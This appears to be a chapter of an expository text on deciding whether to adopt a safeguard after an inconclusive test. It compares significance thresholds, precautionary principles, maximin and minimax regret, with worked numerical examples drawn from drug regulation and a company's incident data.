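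Only one useless safeguard in 40 passes the test, but nearly half of the safeguards that the company adopts are useless, because the pool of candidates contained so many useless ones. A manager who knew the composition of this pool and maximised expected value would require an estimate above 22.8, which is stricter than the significance test. The advantage of the significance test is that nobody has to know the composition of the pool or agree on a prior. This matters most when the people assessing the evidence have a reason to be optimistic.

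### Deterring people who know that their product doesn't work

The case for thresholds is stronger when the people proposing measures know more than the people approving them. Tetenov models approval as a game between a regulator and the proponents of innovations, such as drug companies. A company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator doesn't. A trial costs the company *c* dollars, and approval is worth *b* dollars to it even if the drug is useless. If a useless drug passes the trial with probability *α*, the company's expected profit from testing it is:

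expected profit = *α* × *b* − *c*

This is negative if *α* is less than *c* ÷ *b*. By committing itself to a test with a level below that ratio, the regulator can make it unprofitable for a company to test a drug it knows is useless. The regulator needs no prior about drug quality. If companies did not respond to incentives, a regulator who wanted to rule out any expected loss would have to reject everything. Because the test deters companies with bad drugs, the regulator can approve the drugs that pass.

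The argument assumes a large supply of bad ideas. Tetenov gives the example of school reforms, which anyone could invent by the thousand. If tests are cheap and the threshold is low, some bad reforms will pass by luck.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A trial costs 10 million dollars, and the chance of approval is 5 per cent for an ineffective drug and 80 per cent for an effective one. If approval is worth 100 million dollars, a company that knows its drug is ineffective can expect to earn 5 million from a trial, which is less than the trial costs, so it does not run one. If approval is worth a billion dollars, the company can expect to earn 50 million, an average profit of 40 million after paying for the trial.

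Suppose there are 20 such ineffective drugs for every effective one. On average, the regulator approves one ineffective drug for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56 per cent of approved drugs don't work. If the regulator lowers the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 0.5 per cent, the expected return falls to 5 million dollars and the maker again decides not to test it. The stricter test therefore deters makers from testing some ineffective drugs and rejects more of those they do test.

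Bates and colleagues applied the same reasoning to simplified versions of the standards that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to approve medicines. They assumed that the final trials cost $50 million in total.

| Evidence required | Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | If $10 billion | If $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant at 5 per cent | 0.0625 per cent | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
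| One trial, significant at 1 per cent | 0.5 per cent | −$45 million | About zero | +$450 million |
| Two trials, at least one significant at 5 per cent | 4.94 per cent | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last standard is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. Bates and colleagues warn that loosening the standard generally could encourage companies to run trials of unpromising drugs.

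The right threshold depends on the cost of a trial and the value of approval, so none of this justifies 5 per cent as a universal threshold. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) puts the right level at around 15 per cent for an average final-stage drug trial. Bates and colleagues reach stricter figures for some drugs because they consider unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable products.

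They also propose replacing the all-or-nothing threshold with a cap on profits that rises with the strength of the evidence. The cap is the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most one if the drug doesn't work, so the maker of a useless drug can expect to recover no more than it spent. For example, if a company spent 10 million dollars on a trial and the drug passed a test at the 5 per cent level, the company could earn up to 200 million, 20 times what it spent.

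Drug companies seldom know for certain that a product is useless. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation also leaves out lawsuits, sceptical insurers and damage to a company's reputation. Tetenov (2014) allows for proponents who are unsure whether their product works, and finds that a significance test still protects the regulator if the evidence follows a normal distribution.

The argument would apply to the worked example if an outside vendor supplied the safeguard and paid for the test. The company wants to deter any vendor whose safeguard prevents fewer than six incidents, so it should test whether the safeguard prevents more than six. The one-sided p-value for that test is 0.27, so the safeguard passes if the test costs the vendor more than 27 per cent of the contract's value. If the test costs 100,000 dollars, the safeguard passes for a contract worth 300,000 dollars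 but not for one worth a million. The argument does not apply if the company's own engineers designed the safeguard and gain nothing from its adoption, because the company then has nobody to deter.

Thresholds also give people a reason to manipulate results. Michaillat and McCloskey point out in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* that researchers pursue significant results because these bring larger rewards. A vendor who secretly ran five tests and reported only the best would get a useless safeguard past a 2.5 per cent threshold about 12 per cent of the time. The company can prevent this by requiring vendors to register each test before it begins.

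### The wish to make a difference

Some people want reliable evidence because they would hate to have spent their own money for nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) examine this attitude in charitable giving in *On the desire to make a difference*. Many donors prefer a programme with a good chance of helping some people to one that has a higher expected benefit but will probably achieve nothing. Others prefer programmes whose effects are well measured. These donors often call themselves risk-averse, but Greaves and colleagues argue that they are averse to risk in their own contribution, which is different from wanting to avoid bad outcomes for the world.

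They show the difference with a coin toss. If a donor does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The donor can add 10 in either case, for a final value of 20 or 10. Or the donor can add nothing after heads and slightly more than 20 after tails, for a final value of 10 or slightly more than 20. The second option is better for the world, since it has the same chance of 10 and otherwise yields more than 20 instead of exactly 20. But a donor who dislikes the risk of making no difference will choose the first if the excess over 20 is small enough.

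The same attitude can lead a group to an outcome that is certainly worse. In another of their examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe and a risky way of saving lives. The safe option saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky option saves either four lives or none, with equal probability, and if both choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. If both dislike the risk of achieving nothing, and the harm is small enough, both choose the safe option. Together they then save four lives and do some harm, whereas if both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm.

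Greaves and colleagues construct a similar case for people who avoid uncertain probabilities. Two people bet on opposite colours, each choosing between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and one whose mixture is unknown. A win on the known urn saves ten lives, and a win on the unknown urn does slightly more good. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they do more good if both choose the unknown urn. But if each insists on known odds, both choose the known urn.

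These examples work only if one person fails when the other succeeds. If every risky project relied on the same doubtful assumption, they could all fail together, and the group would have a reason for caution. Greaves and colleagues accept that their argument about groups isn't watertight. They conclude that wanting to make a difference is not pure benevolence, but they don't claim it is always wrong. That is a serious criticism for a regulator or a company responsible for other people's safety, because the people at risk gain nothing from the decision-maker being sure of having personally helped.

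### What counts as doing nothing

An aversion to making no difference requires a baseline, and so does any rule that demands evidence only for a change. Tetenov describes conventional tests, when used as decision rules, as "too biased in favor of the status quo". The choice of default can even favour a dangerous change. American states allowed right turns at red lights after small studies found increases in crashes that were not statistically significant. Supporters and opponents of evidence-based AI policy also disagree about who has to produce the evidence.

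The baseline also affects the procedure of Gärdenfors and Sahlin. The table above assigns a certain value of zero to running the service without the safeguard, but the company doesn't know exactly how many incidents will occur without it. Suppose the company instead compares the total cost of incidents and safeguards under each option. Without the safeguard, the count of 52 incidents has a standard error of 7.2, so the top of its 95 per cent interval is about 66 incidents, which would cost 331,000 dollars. With the safeguard, the count of 40 has a standard error of 6.3, so the top of its interval is about 52 incidents. Those incidents and the 30,000-dollar safeguard would cost 292,000 dollars in total.

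The safeguard now has the better worst case, whatever coverage the company chooses. With the same test results and procedure, the company would reject the safeguard if it guards against a bad effect of the safeguard, but adopt it if it guards against a high total cost. This reversal depends on uncertainty about the existing risk. If the company knew from years of records that 52 incidents would occur without the safeguard, the total cost without it would certainly be 260,000 dollars, and at 95 per cent coverage the company would reject the safeguard on either comparison.

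## Adopt as a precaution

When harm is already under way, waiting for reliable evidence can allow it to get worse. *Precautionary Principles*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the possible danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Supporters of the precautionary rule want to avoid such mistakes by acting before there is proof.

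### The parts of a precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers have written many versions of the rule, mostly for environmental policy. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), finds three parts in any application: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge that justifies acting, and a remedy. A strict version might ban any activity that could cause irreversible harm. A milder one might require replacing the activity only if there is some scientific evidence of such harm and a feasible alternative exists.

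The two best-known versions of the precautionary principle are Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) and the Wingspread statement (1998). A group of 32 scientists, activists, officials and scholars agreed on the latter at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which helped convene the meeting, published it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

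| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | "Serious or irreversible" damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| Knowledge | A threat, without "full scientific certainty" | A threat, even if some causes and effects "are not fully established" |
| Remedy | No postponing of cost-effective measures because of uncertainty | Precautionary measures |
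| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity |

The Rio Declaration rules out only one excuse for inaction, a lack of full scientific certainty, so a government may still reject a measure because it costs too much. The Wingspread statement calls for action without limiting it to serious damage, and it does not mention cost. It does ask decision-makers to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

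Both texts deal mainly with doubt about the harm, such as whether a chemical causes disease. The company with the safeguard knows that incidents happen but is unsure how well the safeguard prevents them. If it applied the Rio wording to its incidents, it could not postpone the safeguard just because the p-value is 0.21. But that wording covers only cost-effective measures, and the test does not settle whether the safeguard prevents the six incidents needed to cover its cost.

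A precaution can be smaller than a ban or a full installation. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, suggests matching the response to the evidence, with research for weak evidence of harm, public disclosure for somewhat stronger evidence, and regulation for stronger evidence still. Taking any precaution also has to require some minimum level of evidence, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe. Hopster notes that philosophers have given this minimum several names, including the "anti-paranoia requirement".

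### Precautions on both sides

The company's test is compatible with anything from 30.8 fewer incidents per 10,000 sessions to 6.8 more. A manager could therefore adopt the safeguard as a precaution against incidents or reject it as a precaution against harm from the safeguard itself. Rejecting it could mean giving up a net benefit of 124,000 dollars, because a reduction of 30.8 is far above the break-even effect. Adopting it may cause 6.8 more incidents and lose the company 64,000 dollars.

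Assigning the burden of proof as the Wingspread statement does won't settle the two managers' disagreement, because running the service without the safeguard and installing it are both activities that may harm users. On this evidence, neither manager can show that their preferred option is safer.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, turns this difficulty into a general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the principle is incoherent because there are risks on all sides and precautions create dangers of their own. His earlier article described the strong principle as "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Sunstein accepts weak versions, such as the Rio Declaration's, but regards them as truisms. They are useful mainly against people who demand certainty, such as the nearly one-fifth of Americans who agreed in a survey that nobody should take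 costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, assume that nature is benign, and focus on the dangers that come easily to mind. Governments are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. At the company, a manager who has just dealt with a serious incident will probably worry about incidents, and one who remembers a faulty filter about the safeguard.

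Steel examines several replies to this objection and finds most of them inadequate. One is to ignore any risk for which the evidence falls below a fixed minimum. This fails if the evidence for the precaution's side effects also reaches the minimum, as it does here. The two ends of the company's interval have the same p-value, so the evidence for each is equally strong. Another reply is to consider only the danger that prompted the precaution. Surgeons who give antibiotics to prevent infection would then ignore the growth of resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no justification for that. A third reply relies on the common belief that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But introducing a regulation is an action, so this belief would count against many regulations that supporters of precaution want.

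### Maximin and its conditions

Some philosophers make precaution more exact with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't require any probabilities, but it is far too cautious if used for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first is the right choice even if the second has a 99 per cent chance of yielding 15.

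In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner therefore defends maximin only for a limited class of decisions. He introduces the idea with an example, which Sunstein quotes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). A person who chooses option A will either receive 100 dollars or be shot, while option B brings either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, B seems the sensible choice.

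Gardiner adapted his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. They require that the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities and cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options that maximin excludes must also have a realistic possibility of unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner argues that climate change meets these conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees because he expects that eliminating the worst climate scenarios would make energy far more expensive and increase unemployment and poverty, so people would have good reason to care about what they were giving up.

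Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to the safeguard because the company's decision doesn't meet its conditions. The company has some information about probabilities from its test, cares about the 124,000 dollars it might gain, and can survive losing 64,000. The principle therefore doesn't recommend both options at once, but the company can't use it to choose between them.

Steel similarly objects that where Gardiner's conditions hold, the decision is easy and several other rules lead to the same choice, so these cases reveal little about what to do when the conditions fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle does. Even so, Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter observe in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (2024) that philosophers increasingly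 favour a special principle for possible catastrophes.

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein himself recommends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators might follow maximin when they face catastrophic risks to which they can't assign probabilities. He and Gardiner now disagree mostly about how often such cases arise and how much a precaution may cost. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it sacrifices little. He warns that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on eliminating one of them and have nothing left for severe harms that are 90 per cent likely.

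### When the remedy may fail

Maximin has another weakness that matters a great deal for safety measures with uncertain effects. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment will work, some think the lake will recover by itself, and some think it will die regardless. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the lake's death has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals a value of −5.

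| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

The worst outcome is that treatment harms the animals and the lake is lost anyway, so maximin rules out treating it. Hansson accepts this and calls doing nothing the precautionary choice. Minimax regret leads to the opposite decision. More generally, maximin rules out any remedy that has a drawback and may fail completely, since the worst case is then the original harm plus the drawback. Gardiner's conditions, as Steel summarizes them, avoid this problem by requiring that the precaution be certain to prevent the catastrophe. Few safety measures are certain to work, and adopting one that was would not require a rule for acting on an inconclusive test.

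### Steel's test of consistency

Steel separates precaution from maximin. He starts from the premise that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, and so argues that decision-makers should avoid any rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A company that took this view could hardly require a statistically significant result for every safeguard against a serious harm.

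He also requires proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. If both the safeguard and a cheaper manual check passed, the company should prefer the manual check.

In a simple version of the principle, the company would avoid any option that might lead to more incidents than the alternative. This version fails the consistency test because, given the data, either option could be worse. But Steel lets decision-makers adjust the three parts of the principle, so the company can set a minimum size for the possible loss. It would then avoid an option if the 95 per cent interval includes a loss at least that large compared with the alternative.

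| Minimum loss that calls for a precaution (dollars per 10,000 sessions) | Avoid going without the safeguard? (possible loss 124,000) | Avoid the safeguard? (possible loss 64,000) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Yes | Yes | Contradiction |
| 100,000 | Yes | No | Adopt |
| 150,000 | No | No | No precaution required |

The company has a consistent reason to adopt the safeguard if the minimum is between 64,000 and 124,000 dollars, but it has no consistent reason to reject it at any minimum. This answers Sunstein by showing that a precautionary principle can treat both dangers alike and still favour one option.

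However, the answer depends on how the company reads its data. The interval is centred on 12 incidents, twice the break-even effect, so going without the safeguard must carry the larger possible loss. If the company instead uses the sceptical prior, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, the 95 per cent range after the test runs from 6.1 more incidents to 11.3 fewer. The company could then lose about 61,000 dollars by adopting the safeguard, but only about 26,000 by going without it. With a minimum of 50,000 dollars, it has a consistent reason to reject the safeguard. Steel's test removes the contradiction, but the managers still have to agree on what the evidence shows.

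### If one incident in a thousand is catastrophic

Suppose that one incident in every thousand costs 10 million dollars instead of 5,000. The average cost of an incident rises to about 15,000 dollars, and the safeguard breaks even if it prevents two incidents per 10,000 sessions instead of six. The manager with the sceptical prior, who expects it to prevent 2.6 incidents, now expects to gain about 8,500 dollars by adopting it instead of losing about 17,000. In Steel's test, with the original interval, the possible loss from going without the safeguard grows to about 432,000 dollars, compared with 132,000 from adopting it.

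This calculation assumes that the safeguard prevents catastrophic incidents in the same proportion as ordinary ones. The test provides almost no evidence for that, because there was only about a 9 per cent chance that any of the 92 incidents would be catastrophic. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 23 per cent fall in catastrophic incidents alone, the company would need about 50 million sessions per group.

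If the safeguard stops only ordinary incidents, the sceptical manager should expect to lose about 17,000 dollars again. The safeguard could also make catastrophes more common, for example if staff trust it too much and stop watching for unusual attacks. Even if it prevents 12 ordinary incidents per 10,000 sessions, its net benefit disappears if catastrophes rise from 52 to 55 per 10 million sessions. The company therefore has to decide mainly from its understanding of how catastrophes happen. The assumption of equal proportions is reasonable if catastrophes begin in the same way as ordinary incidents and the safeguard acts at that early stage, but not if they come from skilled attackers who know how to get round the safeguard.

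Higher stakes don't change the result if maximin is applied literally. A catastrophe is possible with or without the safeguard, so the worst outcome with it is a catastrophe plus a $30,000 bill. As with the lake, the company would have to reject a measure that might prevent a disaster because it could fail.

### Is precaution only expected value with large losses?

The sceptical manager's decision changed under the expected-value rule alone, once the possible losses were large enough. Milder versions of the precautionary principle add little to that rule. Sunstein reports that the European Commission's 2000 guidelines require precautionary measures to be proportionate and based on an examination of costs and benefits. He also points out that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves serious attention, and the expected-value rule supports this, since the expected toll is one death.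 The precautionary principle and the expected-value rule still differ over unknown probabilities, irreversible harm and the burden of proof.

Suppose nobody knows what share of incidents is catastrophic. For the manager with the sceptical prior, the safeguard breaks even if the share is about one in 1,500. If experts agree that the share is at least one in 1,000, the manager can adopt the safeguard without knowing the exact figure. Sunstein recommends this break-even analysis when regulators know the range of possible benefits but not the probabilities within it. If the experts can only place the share between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the range includes the break-even point. The manager then has to choose a best guess to apply the expected-value rule, but can adopt the safeguard under a precautionary rule because the higher shares are realistic.

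The economist Milton Friedman thought people could be treated as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but nobody would want to act on it. The reply is persuasive that such numbers are worth little, but people still have to choose. A manager who spends 30,000 dollars on the safeguard without estimating the share of catastrophic incidents is still acting as if that share were high enough to justify the cost.

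A cautious person may depart from expected value even when the probabilities are known. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) argues that people may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. In one version of the formula, the weight on the better outcome is the square of its probability, and the worse outcome gets the remaining weight. Suppose the safeguard reduces the chance of a 10-million-dollar catastrophe during 10,000 sessions from 5.2 to 4 per cent. The expected value of that reduction is 120,000 dollars. Under the formula, the weight on the catastrophe falls from about 10.1 to 7.8 per cent, so the reduction is worth about 229,000 dollars.

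Unlike maximin, this approach takes every outcome into account, so a precaution's drawbacks can still outweigh its benefits. Buchak also argues that when people choose for others whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. That would apply to a company deciding for its users. The extra weight on bad outcomes matters most for a single decision whose outcomes differ greatly, because repeating a gamble many times makes the average result more predictable. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this caution about risk is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

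The Rio Declaration treats irreversible harm separately. The expected-value rule counts it as one more loss, although a full calculation would include the value of keeping options open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, held by some defenders of precaution, that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary gain can outweigh them. This view would protect people from a trade they could never undo, but it doesn't help them choose when both options carry a small chance of such an outcome. In the company's case, irreversibility favours the safeguard, because the company can switch the safeguard off if it does harm but can't undo a catastrophe. This advantage is reduced because the company might need a very large test to notice the harm.

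The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, but the expected-value rule assigns it to nobody. The Wingspread participants thought existing risk assessment methods gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove that a product had hurt them. They wanted those responsible for an activity to vouch for its harmlessness, in SEHN's words, and to answer for any damage. An AI developer that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out that its model is dangerous accepts a similar burden.

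One practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the people behind an activity is that they can usually produce the relevant information most easily, and the burden gives them a reason to do so. But proving harmlessness may be very expensive, even for a good product. For example, a vendor whose safeguard prevents 12 incidents per 10,000 sessions would need a test with about 50,000 sessions per group to have a good chance of showing that the safeguard doesn't increase incidents. A small vendor might be unable to afford that test, leaving users without a safeguard that works.

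## Minimise the largest regret

Maximin rules out treating the dying lake in Hansson's example, but the minimax-regret rule favours it. A regret is a loss that a different choice would have avoided. The largest possible regret from treating the lake is 5 points, if treatment turns out to be unnecessary or useless. The largest from doing nothing is 7, if treatment would have saved the lake.

The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951, objecting that maximin was "ultrapessimistic" and could make even relevant experiments pointless. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* shows that almost any rule that sometimes adopts a new treatment after a trial will sometimes adopt a harmful one, so under maximin the best rule is never to adopt, whatever the trial's results.

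The economists Charles Manski, Jörg Stoye and Aleksey Tetenov have since applied minimax regret to decisions based on experiments. In *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, Manski (2019) does not object to averaging over a credible prior, but thinks decision-makers often lack one. When they do, he would judge a rule by its largest regret across all the effects they consider possible.

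### Calculating regret

Let *w*(*c*, *s*) be the value of choosing option *c* when the true state of the world is *s*. The regret of *c* in that state is:

regret = (highest value of any option in state *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)

If the choice depends on a test, the regret is an average over all the results the test could give. With two options, it equals the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the loss from that mistake.

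Manski gives the example of a cancer that patients survive for an average of one year with the existing treatment. A new treatment will give them either four months or five years. A conventional trial has a 5 per cent chance of leading doctors to adopt the new treatment if it is worse, and a 20 per cent chance of leading them to reject it if it is better. The regret is 12 days (5 per cent of eight months) if the new treatment is worse and 9.6 months (20 per cent of four years) if it is better. Swapping the two error rates would cut the largest regret to 2.4 months.

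The company's safeguard could have any of a whole range of effects. Let *b* be its true net benefit measured in incidents, which is the number it prevents minus the break-even effect of six. The estimate of *b* follows a bell curve with standard error *s*, here treated as fixed at 9.6. Suppose the company adopts the safeguard whenever the estimate of *b* is positive. If *b* is really positive, the company makes a mistake when chance pushes the estimate below zero, so:

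regret = *b* × Φ(−*b* ÷ *s*) = *s* × *h* × Φ(−*h*), where *h* = *b* ÷ *s*

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Regret is small when *h* is near zero, because little is at stake, and when *h* is large, because mistakes are rare. The derivative is zero at the peak, so Φ(−*h*) equals *h* times the height of the bell curve at *h*, which happens when *h* is about 0.75. The chance of a mistake is then about 23 per cent, and the regret is 0.17 standard errors, or 1.6 incidents per 10,000 sessions. By symmetry, a harmful or useless safeguard can cause the same regret.

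If the company instead requires the estimate of *b* to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the regret from rejecting a good safeguard is *s* × *h* × Φ(1.96 − *h*). This regret peaks at 1.03 standard errors, or 9.8 incidents, when *h* is about 1.64. At that value of *h*, the company would reject the safeguard 62 per cent of the time.

| Adopt if the estimated number of incidents prevented exceeds | Largest regret from wrongly adopting (incidents) | Largest regret from wrongly rejecting (incidents) | Largest regret in dollars |
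|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (break-even) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8,200 |
| 18.8 (significantly above zero) | 0.2 | 6.4 | 32,000 |
| 24.8 (significantly above break-even) | 0.04 | 9.8 | 49,200 |

The company's estimate is 12, so it adopts the safeguard if its threshold is six.

No other rule has a smaller maximum regret. If the true effect is equally likely to be 7.2 incidents (0.75 standard errors) above or below break-even, the company does best to act as if the effect closer to its estimate is the true one, which means adopting when the estimate exceeds six. Its average regret is then 1.6 incidents. Any other rule averages at least 1.6 over the same two effects, so its regret is at least 1.6 for one of them.

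This proof relies on the bell curve. *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) gives exact solutions for small trials in which each patient's treatment either succeeds or fails. If the two groups are the same size, the best rule is to choose the treatment with more successes and toss a coin if they tie. If a coin toss assigned each patient to a treatment and the groups came out unequal, the rule gives each treatment half a point per success and subtracts half a point per failure. A new treatment that succeeds in 5 patients out of 7 scores 1.5, and an old one that succeeds in 9 out of 13 scores 2.5, so the rule selects the old treatment despite its lower success rate. Stoye's exact result leaves out the cost of treatment, so the company must use the bell-curve version, which is a good approximation with 92 incidents.

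### Smaller trials

Manski and Tetenov used regret to reconsider how large a trial needs to be. With 145 patients in each group, doctors who choose the treatment with the higher success rate have a maximum regret of 1 percentage point of success. If they use a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the maximum is 5 points. The test does worst when the new treatment raises the success rate by about 8 points, which it misses about 60 per cent of the time.

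Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, proposed making a trial just large enough to keep the largest regret below a tolerable amount, ε, and derived simple conditions for doing so. For two treatments with *n* patients each, and outcomes that vary over a range *M*, the largest regret is at most 0.43 × *M* ÷ √*n*. This formula is easy to use but greatly overestimates the number of patients needed. To guarantee regret of at most one percentage point, it requires about 1,840 patients per group, while 145 are enough by exact calculation.

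To limit its maximum regret to one incident per 10,000 sessions, the company needs about 27,000 sessions per group if it adopts the measure whenever the estimated effect exceeds break-even. It needs about 970,000 per group if it adopts only when the estimate is significantly above break-even.

### Giving more weight to mistaken adoption

A company may think it worse to install a bad safeguard than to miss a good one. In *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, Tetenov (2012) allows for this by multiplying the regret from wrongful adoption by a factor *K*. The best threshold makes the largest weighted regret from wrongful adoption equal to the largest regret from wrongful rejection.

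A *K* of 102 would justify a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. Opocher (2026), in a review of this research, *Producing Policy Recommendations*, puts the figure for the 1 per cent level at about 970. By the same formula, the 1.96 threshold corresponds to a *K* of about 280. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, says that typical forms of risk aversion don't easily justify such tests either, and defends them on grounds of deterrence.

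The company's estimate is 0.63 standard errors above break-even, so the company should adopt the safeguard unless it considers a dollar lost by wrongly adopting the safeguard more than about five times as bad as a dollar lost by wrongly rejecting it. Few managers would put the ratio near 280, but some might put it above five if the safeguard could harm users who had no say in the decision.

### Adopting for part of the population

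A larger test reduces chance error but leaves other doubts. The company may have tested the safeguard only on volunteers, or attackers may change their methods once every session has it. Economists call an effect partly identified if even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it to a range.

Suppose a huge test shows that the safeguard prevents exactly 12 incidents per 10,000 sessions among volunteers, and the engineers think the number for all users could be anything from 0 to 24. The net benefit is then between a loss of 6 incidents and a gain of 18. If the company gives the safeguard to a share *z* of its sessions, its regret is 6 × *z* at the bottom of the range and 18 × (1 − *z*) at the top. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens when *z* is 75 per cent. The largest regret is then 4.5 incidents, compared with 6 if every session has the safeguard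 and 18 if none does. In general, the best share is the largest possible gain divided by the sum of that gain and the largest possible loss.

The company usually has to deal with chance error as well. Opocher describes a rule for this combination that Stoye published in 2012. If the effect on all users may differ from the effect in the test by up to 1.25 standard errors either way (12 incidents in the original test), the company should still install the safeguard everywhere or nowhere, depending on its estimate. If the difference could be as large as 20 incidents, the company should use the safeguard in about 68 per cent of sessions.

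The limit is lower after a larger test. With 200,000 sessions per group, partial adoption is best if the difference could exceed 2.7 incidents. Stoye's rule minimises regret averaged over all possible test results. Chance error in a smaller test would sometimes lead the company to adopt and sometimes to reject, which spreads the risk much as partial adoption does. A larger test is more precise and nearly always leads to the same decision, so the company has to spread the risk deliberately by adopting partially.

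A company that wants to avoid large regrets has another reason for partial adoption, even if it has no doubts about volunteers or attackers. If it squares each regret before averaging, so that a regret twice as large counts four times as much, Opocher's formula gives a share of 82 per cent on the original test. However, in a simulation in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) with a true net benefit of one standard error, partial adoption raised the average regret from 0.16 to 0.21 standard errors.

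Opocher doubts that policymakers would ever allocate a measure to a whole population by lottery. An online company can do this easily, since it already randomises sessions for its tests. A road authority could put warning signs at a randomly chosen two-thirds of its junctions, but it would have to explain to people who crashed at the others why those junctions had no signs.

### When an extra option changes the choice

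The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret can make a choice between two options depend on a third that nobody takes. Suppose the company doesn't know whether its incidents come mainly from attacks or from mistakes. A filter would stop attacks, and staff training would prevent mistakes.

| Option | Net benefit if mainly attacks (dollars) | Net benefit if mainly mistakes (dollars) | Largest regret without training on the list | Largest regret with training on the list |
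|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Filter | +90,000 | −30,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Training | −50,000 | +70,000 | – | 140,000 |

If the only options are the filter and doing nothing, the company adopts the filter. Adding training as an option raises the filter's largest regret to 100,000 dollars, because training would have been that much better if mistakes were the cause. The company then does nothing, even though it also rejects training. Under the expected-value rule, with both causes equally likely, it would choose the filter whether or not training was an option.

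Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that the effect on welfare is what matters, and that no other option does at least as well as a unique minimax-regret choice in every state. The economist Amartya Sen likewise argued against judging a decision rule by such axioms without considering the context. These replies show that the company's choice is defensible, but a practical problem remains, because an opponent of the filter could still block it by proposing training. This problem doesn't arise if the only choice is whether to adopt one safeguard.

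### Which effects count as possible

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but someone has to decide which effects are possible, and Manski accepts that this is subjective. In the original test, the choice matters little. If the company were certain that the safeguard couldn't prevent more than eight incidents, the threshold would rise from six to about nine, and the estimate of 12 would still exceed it. The choice matters more when the effect is partly identified. If the engineers put the bottom of their range at 12 extra incidents instead of zero, the best share would fall from 75 to 50 per cent.

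Admitting too many possibilities can make the data useless. Suppose the company decides separately for each user based on the exact age of the account, and allows the effect to vary with age in any way. The test will almost never include another account of exactly the same age. Stoye showed that in such cases the rule is to toss a coin for each user, whatever the test found. His later work shows that the company can learn from similar accounts if it limits how much the effect may vary between them, but it must also use judgement to set that limit.

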